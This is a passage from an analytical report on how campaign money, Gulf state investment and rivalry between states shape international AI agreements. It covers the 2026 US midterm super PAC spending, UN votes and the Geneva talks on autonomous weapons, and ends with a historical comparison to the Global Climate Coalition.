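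State interest explains the security carve-out better than company influence does. No company appears in the account of that carve-out, and the government with the largest AI industry wanted wider coverage. The evidence on private companies is much more balanced. Companies would have kept quiet if governments feared losing their investment, but also if the American government simply happened to want the same thing they did. And if Congress had passed no AI law because companies lobbied against one, companies were partly responsible for the limits on the negotiators' authority.

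Most of the records that could settle this are confidential. In April 2025 the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory papers, including states' positions, were not open to the public. The Council of Europe has kept such papers confidential since the 1960s, when its ministers rejected a proposal to publish them.

The most useful documents would be the American delegation's 2022 instructions, the memos behind them and a list of the officials' earlier meetings with companies. If the memos discussed only the limits of presidential authority, state interest would be the better explanation. If officials worried about losing investment before any company had raised the issue, that would be rare direct evidence of structural power. A company letter asking for an opt-in clause before the government proposed one would suggest ordinary lobbying. British, Canadian and Japanese files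 would show whether those governments reached the same position independently or followed the United States.

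## Does money from investors and companies decide what governments accept?

American negotiators in Strasbourg could promise little about private companies because Congress had passed no general law on AI. Whoever influences Congress can therefore affect what the United States can accept abroad. Investors and AI companies spent heavily on the party primaries and the November 2026 midterm elections, when voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

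### Who paid, and what they wanted

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Leading the Future says it supports regulating AI but thinks Congress should take the lead.

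Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a filing with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.3 million in receipts from August to December 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a tracker of election filings. That brings the lead committee's total to about $75 million.

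News reports often put it at $125 million. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* gives that figure for 2025 alone, two and a half times what the filing shows. The difference may be pledges. Some later reports may also have counted gifts twice, because the filing lists Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million once under the firm's name and again, in two halves, under its founders' names. Counting both $25 million gifts twice would add exactly the missing $50 million.

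The lead committee passes most of its money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) and found that the ads often do not mention AI. The network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Winning with such ads gives candidates no mandate from voters to regulate AI lightly. The network has also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

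On the other side, the Public First network supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has given it $40 million, which newspapers at first described as election funding. In April 2026, after questions from a news site, the company disclosed that it had barred this use (Transformer, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Anthropic (2026) repeated in July that neither of its two donations may be used to influence the election of any candidate.

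Anthropic's money can pay for staff and public education that other donors would otherwise have to fund, which limits the restriction's effect. Koltai found that the nonprofit had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Amodei gave the super PACs $1 million of his own money and that five other people at Anthropic gave about $2.2 million.

Meta concentrated on the states. It put $65 million into two super PACs to counter what it saw as a flood of burdensome state AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The four super PACs Meta lists on its website had spent only $1.9 million by June 2026, and the two largest were dormant, according to an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Unspent money can still influence state legislators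 who fear it will be used against them.

| Network | Main known donors | Aim | Direct spending on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light federal rules that override state laws | $37.3 million on 50 federal races |
| Public First | Public First Action, staff of Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | $23.3 million on 14 federal races by late October |
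| Meta's committees | Meta | Fewer state rules on AI | $1.9 million by June |

The networks report higher totals. Public First puts its midterm spending at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI money was still a small part of election spending. Stan reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 seats, which is less than 1% of Koltai's figure of $11 billion for all political advertising. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

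### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on the primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It spent more than $8 million of this opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator running in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to be more open about safety. He was the only candidate the network opposed, and he lost the Democratic primary in June.

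Bores and his opponent had nearly equal money behind them, so his defeat is not a clear case of money beating a regulator. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million in support of Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. The winner, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and endorsements from the state's governor and the district's retiring representative. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's add up to a little over $18 million.

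Bores was also an underdog from the start. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and a 31% chance the day before the vote. He finished about four points behind Lasher. The attacks may have hurt him, but they may also have made him better known and brought in donors he wouldn't otherwise have had. We can't tell from the result which effect was larger.

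The industry gained little on policy. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians than about this seat. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Many people credit Fairshake with producing a Congress friendly to the cryptocurrency industry. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores warned the spending against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. If he was right, the main effect would be that legislators don't introduce bills, which election results would not show.

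There are signs that the threat backfired. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Brown won a Senate seat again in November, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

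### Why a high success rate proves little

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and at least 41 of them (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the count. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). These win rates are very weak evidence of whose money worked better.

Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning without its help. If its money does nothing at all, it can still expect:

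40 × 90% = 36 wins

Now suppose the money does raise each candidate's chance of winning, to 92%. The committee can then expect 36.8 wins, less than one more than before. Luck alone could easily produce 34 or 38 wins, so nobody could detect the effect by counting wins.

Leading the Future backed many candidates who were already likely to win. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, it supported Republicans who were already the front-runners for Senate nominations and had Trump's endorsement (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). Public First also backed the Oklahoma candidate, Kevin Hern, so his race can't show which network's money was more effective. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

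Leading the Future did badly in the riskier November races. Committees linked to it spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates the network backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost, but a Democrat it backed held a contested seat in Florida.

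Democrats did well across the country, so these defeats don't prove that AI money repels voters. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including most of those backed by Public First, which campaigned for stricter rules. A fair test would compare the candidates with similar ones in similar districts who received no AI money.

### What campaign money can buy

In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt addressed the selection problem by comparing US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that differences in their appeal largely cancelled out. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, won a candidate less than a third of one percent of the vote.

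Field experiments support the same conclusion. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. They found that persuasion was more likely to work in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Leading the Future's preference for primaries was therefore sensible. The network itself gave a similar reason, saying that early spending makes candidates better known and can shape their approach to AI policy.

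Donors also hope to influence how politicians vote in office. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes in the opposite direction from what donors wanted. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so a simple correlation between contributions and votes overstates the effect of the contributions.

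The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings on behalf of local supporters. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available to the donors.

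This would explain why a super PAC spends money on candidates who are going to win anyway. The ads don't change the result, but the candidate will soon hold office and may remember who helped. Access matters most when legislators decide which bills to write and which clauses to drop, and studies of final votes miss those stages. However, most of the older research covers contributions with legal limits. Super PACs have existed only since 2010, and their multimillion-dollar campaigns may have effects that those studies could not measure.

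The first signs from 2026 are mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a Californian Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, but he may have held that view already. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, predicts that the spending is "absolutely going to pay off" in the new Congress, which doesn't meet until January 2027.

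Public opinion weakens the donors' influence. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear these voters more than pro-AI spending. This fits Olson's view that a single industry has its greatest advantage on issues the public isn't following.

### From campaign donors to foreign policy

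Campaign money could affect an international agreement only by changing what the American government is willing or able to accept. The fight over state AI laws is the most plausible route. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Leading the Future received its first large donation in August.

The White House then pursued the same goal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and two advisers, Sacks and Kratsios, to draft a federal law that would override them. Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt the plan that the White House published in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Congress had not adopted the plan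 by the midterms.

The content of a federal law matters more for international agreements than whether it overrides state laws. If Congress replaced state laws with very light federal rules, American diplomats would have even less to offer other countries. But a strict federal law would give them a set of duties for private companies that Congress had already accepted, which they lacked in Strasbourg.

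Investors also influence policy from inside the government. Sacks stayed at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised the White House. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had granted him ethics waivers. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Kratsios, who rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and later for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

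These careers show that investors had access to policymakers, and that some were policymakers themselves. But an official who has worked in venture capital may oppose regulation out of conviction, and a president who already opposes it will look for advisers who agree.

The order of events suggests that super PAC money was not the original cause of the policy. Trump promised to cancel President Biden's order on AI in December 2023, months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, half a year before Leading the Future raised any money. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's own super PAC, but that gift came after the refusal in Paris. Later gifts may have helped to keep the policy in place, and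 private conversations before 2025 could have influenced it, but election filings do not show either effect.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and OpenAI's president funded Leading the Future | Election filings | Documented |
| The network sought to override state AI laws | Its own statements and its nonprofit's appeal to Congress | Documented |
| People from venture capital helped write federal AI policy | Their appointments and the executive order | Documented |
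| The money changed who sits in Congress | Bores's narrow defeat, which has other explanations | Inferred |
| Donors persuaded the White House to seek an override | Shared aims and personal ties | Inferred |
| Donors caused the refusal of international rules | Shared aims, though the refusal came before the super PAC money | Inferred |

OpenAI's position is hard to infer from its president's donations. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that the company's global policy chief helped to conceive the group that became Leading the Future. The AI companies, however, stress that the political groups are independent of them. Altman asked the Security Council for international safeguards, and by October 2026, Stan reports, he was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

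Election spending that looks wasted could matter more if a president ever sent the Senate a strict AI treaty, because 34 senators could block it. Senators from safe states would count as much in that vote as those from contested states. NDTV Profit similarly argues that ordinary laws are much easier to stop or dilute than to pass.

### Gulf state funds

Authoritarian governments control some of the investors in leading AI companies. V-Dem classifies the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman as autocracies, and funds from all four have invested in American developers. The companies have named most of these funds in their announcements.

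| Investor | Who controls it | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi; its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser | OpenAI and xAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | The state of Qatar | xAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025 |
| Oman Investment Authority | The state of Oman | xAI in 2024 |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | xAI in 2026 |

The announcements seldom give the size of each fund's stake or any rights that come with it. More is known about the shares in Anthropic that FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold in 2024. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of them. CNBC reported that the shares carried no voting rights and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

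An investor without votes can still have influence if the company hopes for more money later. Amodei recognised this in a message to employees that Wired published in July 2025, when Anthropic was considering investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wanted the investment to be purely financial and give the investors no control, but he conceded that the prospect of future funding could give them some soft power and make their requests harder to resist. A government would then have the kind of structural power over a company that companies have over governments.

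Gulf governments' investments give them an opportunity to influence AI companies, but don't show that these governments have changed any company's position on an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both made their appeals to the Security Council after taking Gulf money, and the UAE itself signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. These positions are some reason to doubt that the investments have had such an effect, but they are weak evidence because none is binding. Stronger evidence of influence would have to come from investment contracts, board papers or messages in which a fund asked a company to oppose a particular clause.

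Gulf governments have a more obvious interest in American chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to give the UAE much wider access to advanced chips. That same month, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The New York Times examined both deals and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. Even an explicit exchange would have concerned American export controls, which are national policy and not part of any international agreement on AI.

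Gulf states' dependence on American chips also gives the United States influence over them. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A government that needs American approval for its data centres has good reason not to lead a campaign for rules that the United States rejects, even if it owns shares in American companies.

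## Which governments voted against or blocked AI agreements

Private pressure on a government is hard to observe, but votes and signatures are public, and delegates usually object in front of witnesses. If authoritarian governments are the main obstacle to agreements on AI, they should oppose them more often than democracies do, but if it is rivalry between states, the opposition should come from those with a technological lead or an arms programme to protect, whether or not they are democracies.

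The table covers six decisions from 2025 and 2026. It uses V-Dem's classification of countries as democracies or autocracies, but leaves out the two subtypes of each. For texts that leaders could choose to sign, it lists only the most prominent countries that did not sign.

| Decision | Result | Against, or did not sign | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | United States, Britain (democracies) | – |
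| Appointing the UN's AI panel, 12 February 2026 | 117 to 2 | United States, Paraguay (democracies) | Tunisia (autocracy), Ukraine (autocracy, near the border) |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | The United States signed | No known refusal by a leading AI power | – |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | 22 leaders signed at launch | United States, Britain, France (democracies), China (autocracy) | – |
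| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 to 5 | United States, Israel (democracies), Russia, Belarus, North Korea (autocracies) | Nine, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia (autocracies) |
| Geneva weapons conference, November 2026 | Two more years of talks, by consensus | Against binding rules: United States, Israel (democracies), Russia (autocracy) | – |

The first five decisions created no legal duties. The Geneva conference created none either, but it had to decide whether governments would start negotiating rules that could bind them.

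### Refusing texts that do not bind

Among the leading AI powers, the United States has rejected international AI agreements most often. The United States and Britain, both democracies, refused to sign the Paris statement. The American objection was to regulation, and Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. China and India, which V-Dem classes as autocracies, both signed.

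On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted on a list of 40 experts for a panel that already existed. The United States asked for a recorded vote, which made each government's choice public. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been called. Of the 193 members, 121 voted for, voted against or abstained, and the other 72 recorded no position.

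Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian state institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Israel, which later voted against the weapons resolution, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. The United States voted against the appointments but did not block them, and they passed easily.

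The New Delhi declaration attracted wide support because India wanted as many signatures as possible. Common Dreams (2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the day before the release that "we are just trying to maximize the number" and that he hoped for more than 80. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, could sign because the declaration contained no call for it.

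A government gives up almost nothing by signing a text like this, so its signature is little evidence of what it would accept in a treaty. A refusal is slightly more informative, because the government passes up an easy gesture. But a missing signature on the September call is weak evidence of opposition, because the leaders of Norway and Finland gathered the names themselves and other governments had their own proposals. In September, Singapore's foreign minister told the General Assembly that members should consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", according to The Irish Times. France launched the Paris Call in November.

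### Five votes against rules for autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some of these weapons do not use AI and that a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person decides whether to fire. The laws of war already apply to all of these weapons, including the rule that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own.

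In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee, on which every UN member sits, called for negotiations on such rules by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, so the shares that voted against were roughly:

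Autocracies: 3 ÷ 91 = 3.3%

Democracies: 2 ÷ 88 = 2.3%

One more vote against by a democracy would have reversed the order. More than half of the world's autocracies must have voted for the resolution, even if every state that abstained or was absent was an autocracy. The opponents have more in common militarily than politically. The United States, Russia and Israel all develop AI-assisted weapons. North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo the week before the Geneva conference, and Belarus is Russia's closest ally.

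In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against an earlier resolution on the subject. The United States and Israel later voted against the new one, but both remained democracies by V-Dem's measure, so a change of regime type can't explain their votes. The new resolution asked for negotiations, while the 2024 text asked only for consultations. The United States had also changed presidents. Either difference could explain the US vote.

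### The clauses that disappeared in September

Before the Geneva conference, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years trying to agree on what an instrument on autonomous weapons might contain. They adopted a report by consensus in early September 2026. The report includes a working description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to keep people accountable.

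At a preparatory meeting the following week, several delegations welcomed the report but listed provisions that had been dropped from it, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil's delegate said that every previous draft had required the weapons to be reliable and predictable and their use to be traceable, but the final report did not. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said the report also left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, which had had broad support throughout the talks.

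Austria blamed "a few delegations" that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The news agency RBC-Ukraine named the United States and Russia. It reported that their delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a human check targets chosen in advance by AI before a strike.

This comes closer to obstruction than any of the votes in the table. The clauses were in the drafts, and Ireland's delegate said most parties wanted at least some of them, but they disappeared when a few states insisted on removing them. The evidence for which states did so comes largely from one news report. If the report is accurate, a democracy and an autocracy together weakened the text at a stage that received far less attention than the public votes.

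### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met on 16 November for a review conference, held every five years, where every decision required consensus. Shortly before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged them to negotiate a new protocol, or additional treaty, within one year.

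Russia stopped the conference before it could adopt an agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the meeting before noon and held private consultations for the rest of the day without finding a solution. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to a report by the German news agency DPA cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

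Russia had used the same objection for years:

- In November 2023 it forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally and negotiate the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.
- In November 2024 it agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted observers, and the meeting again took place informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).
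- In November 2025 the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Its Ugandan president had accepted the post on the understanding that it would be short, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* recorded.

Campaigners thought Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Russia's statements at the preparatory meeting in September support this. According to a second transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the Russian delegate complained of "accusatory, politicized statements against States Parties" and accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that non-governmental groups kept to their specialist subjects and accused no one.

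The delays continued through the week. That Thursday, Russian delegates repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a news summary written before the talks ended. Some states that are not parties to the convention were shut out of the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest.

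When delegates did discuss the substance, they had two proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on earlier weapons treaties, answered that governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

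Delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

| | Seven states | United States | Final mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One year | Five years | Two years |
| Legal force | Binding | Optional guidelines | Left open |
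| Task | Negotiate a treaty | Draft guidelines | Elaborate an instrument |

The timing is much closer to what the seven states wanted, but neither side won on legal force, which matters more. The mandate is also a small advance on the previous one, because the experts now have to draft the instrument itself, not just "consider and formulate" "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). But any party can still block the result, and campaigners fear that another two years of talks will let the weapons spread.

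Russia clearly obstructed the proceedings, but it is much less clear whether it prevented a mandate for a binding treaty, because the United States and Israel also opposed one and either could have blocked it alone. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

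The Russian delays had a more certain effect on the conference's review of how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the procedural disputes had prevented that review. Governments accused of breaking the rules, including Russia, therefore avoided a discussion of their conduct.

### What the other governments wanted

Press accounts contradict one another on whether European governments supported new binding rules. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed a new binding law, although it also says that European states supported a new protocol or were open to one. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The governments' own statements from September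 are more reliable.

| Government | V-Dem class | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Autocracy | No convincing case for new limits; each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control |
| United States | Democracy | Several more years of work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges between states |
| Israel | Democracy | More discussion, with the legal nature of any result left open |
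| India | Autocracy | More deliberation; rules should not impede legitimate research |
| Singapore | Autocracy | A binding treaty would be premature without the states that have the weapons |
| Japan, South Korea | Democracies | More talks in the same forum, with the major powers included |
| Britain, Germany, Italy | Democracies | A new mandate that everyone can accept |
| France | Democracy | Open to a mandate to negotiate, but ready to accept less |
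| China | Autocracy | New rules for emerging technologies; a mandate that everyone can accept |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand | Democracies | Negotiate a new protocol now |
| Cuba | Autocracy | Negotiate a binding instrument without delay |

Britain, Germany and Italy neither asked for binding rules nor spoke against them. Under consensus the most reluctant state decides, so their position helped Russia and the United States in practice. France went further and, HeadTopics reported, tried during the conference to win support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. France therefore should not be counted as a supporter of a strict timetable, and probably not as an opponent of all binding law. These governments may have changed their positions by November, which would explain some of the contradictions in the press.

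The EU's common position had been more ambitious than those of its largest members. In a 2025 statement, the EU said it expected concrete results from the convention by the end of 2026 and backed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

Some democracies were reluctant to negotiate a treaty before Trump returned to office, although the open votes against UN texts came after his return. In 2018, a campaigner named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. Reuters reported that Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty at the previous review conference, in 2021, when Joe Biden was the American president.

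China and Iran both said in November that they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3. A month earlier, both had abstained on a resolution calling for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told The Straits Times that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China's openness may well be sincere, but because Russia and the United States were certain to prevent a binding mandate, China got credit for supporting rules without having to accept any.

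Several autocracies went further than China. Algeria, speaking for the African parties to the convention, called for negotiations, and Cuba complained that the experts had deleted bans and references to ethics from the September report.

### How much do arms makers influence the talks?

Arms makers have an interest in the result because a treaty could ban products they are developing. Foundation Future Industries, an American robotics start-up backed by the president's son Eric Trump, told the Financial Times that it was in talks to supply Israel with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for operations in Gaza's tunnels, possibly including combat, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. Israel and the United States both voted against the October resolution.

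The company's commercial interest and family connection to the president would justify an investigation, but they aren't evidence that it asked either government to oppose a treaty. No leaked letter, meeting record or proposed amendment has linked an arms maker to a change in the Geneva texts. Far less is on the public record than for the EU's AI Act, where campaigners could compare drafts with lobbying papers.

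Arms makers were also absent from the public debate. The four observer organisations that spoke when the preparatory meeting discussed autonomous weapons were the ICRC, a peace group, a youth initiative on the laws of war, and an institute that advises negotiators, none of them companies. But an arms maker has little need to speak at such a meeting, because its main customer, the defence ministry, helps write its country's position. India's request that rules should not impede research could have come from its own arms programme, from companies or from both. Ministry files on these positions are often secret, so the public record could look the same whether arms makers had strong influence or none.

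### What the votes can settle

The rivalry explanation fits these decisions best. The firmest opponents of binding rules in Geneva were two democracies and an autocracy, all of which develop AI weapons. Smaller states without a large arms programme, both democracies and autocracies, asked for a treaty. But the explanation fits only loosely, because Britain, France, South Korea and China also build such weapons and were less hostile than the United States, and rivalry doesn't obviously explain why Paraguay voted against a panel of scientists.

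Authoritarian rule explains the outcomes poorly, since most autocracies supported the weapons resolution. It better explains Russia's conduct. Scholars such as Ginsburg would expect an authoritarian government to fear outside critics and reviews of its behaviour, and Russia spent years trying to restrict such critics and helped to prevent such reviews. Yet no other autocracy joined Russia on the opening day in Geneva, although Iran and North Korea had backed strict vetting of outside groups in the cybercrime talks in Vienna. Russia was also fighting a war in which observers accused it of using these weapons, and a democracy in that position might dislike observers too.

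Voting records alone can't show whether industry has captured AI agreements. At the Geneva talks, delegates from Britain, France, Singapore and the United States all asked for more technical expertise, but the companies that have it were not among the observers who spoke. Defenders of industry could point to this as a weakness of the talks.

These six decisions are weak evidence of any pattern because they are so few and are not independent. The same American administration took part in all six, and the two on weapons came a month apart. Of the six, only the Geneva conference involved possible legal duties. The Council of Europe treaty adds a second such case. The governments that threatened not to sign it were all democracies, but China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

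The supporters of a weapons treaty may also decide not to wait for consensus. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of parties call a special conference, as Panama and the State of Palestine pointed out in September. No single government could then block the negotiations from being held, though one might still be able to block their result. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had told governments that they could use another procedure if consensus failed.

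Others want to move the talks outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did before 2008. Russia called discussion elsewhere "counterproductive", and the United States, India and South Korea also want to keep the talks where they are. Three of these four have doubted the need for new rules, and the consensus rule lets them block an agreement. But South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks, because it thinks any rules need to include the states that have the weapons. If the talks stay in Geneva, the experts must recommend by 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding, and China, Iran and France will have to accept or refuse actual duties.

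## Earlier agreements that were blocked or weakened

Most of the letters, drafts and diplomatic instructions behind the agreements on AI are still secret. Researchers can learn much more about older negotiations over dangerous industries from archives, tax filings, voting records and retired officials who are willing to talk. In four of those negotiations, opponents blocked, weakened or postponed rules that many governments wanted on greenhouse gases, plastic, emissions from ships, and inspections for biological weapons.

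### The coalition against the Kyoto Protocol

American manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to resist mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. *The Global Climate Coalition Denial and Delay* (Climate Investigations Center, 2019), a guide to the coalition's surviving documents, reports that oil, coal and electricity companies led it until it closed. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs its history from tax filings, testimony to Congress, archives and interviews. The coalition was not especially rich, with recorded spending of $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001, although a second group that it helped set up launched a $13 million publicity campaign in 1997.

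The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries should have to cut emissions too. Developing countries would not accept binding cuts at the time, so insisting on them was a way to prevent any binding treaty while appearing to demand a stronger one. In December 1995 the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal memo that nearly all the scientific arguments against human-caused warming were false, but it kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts.

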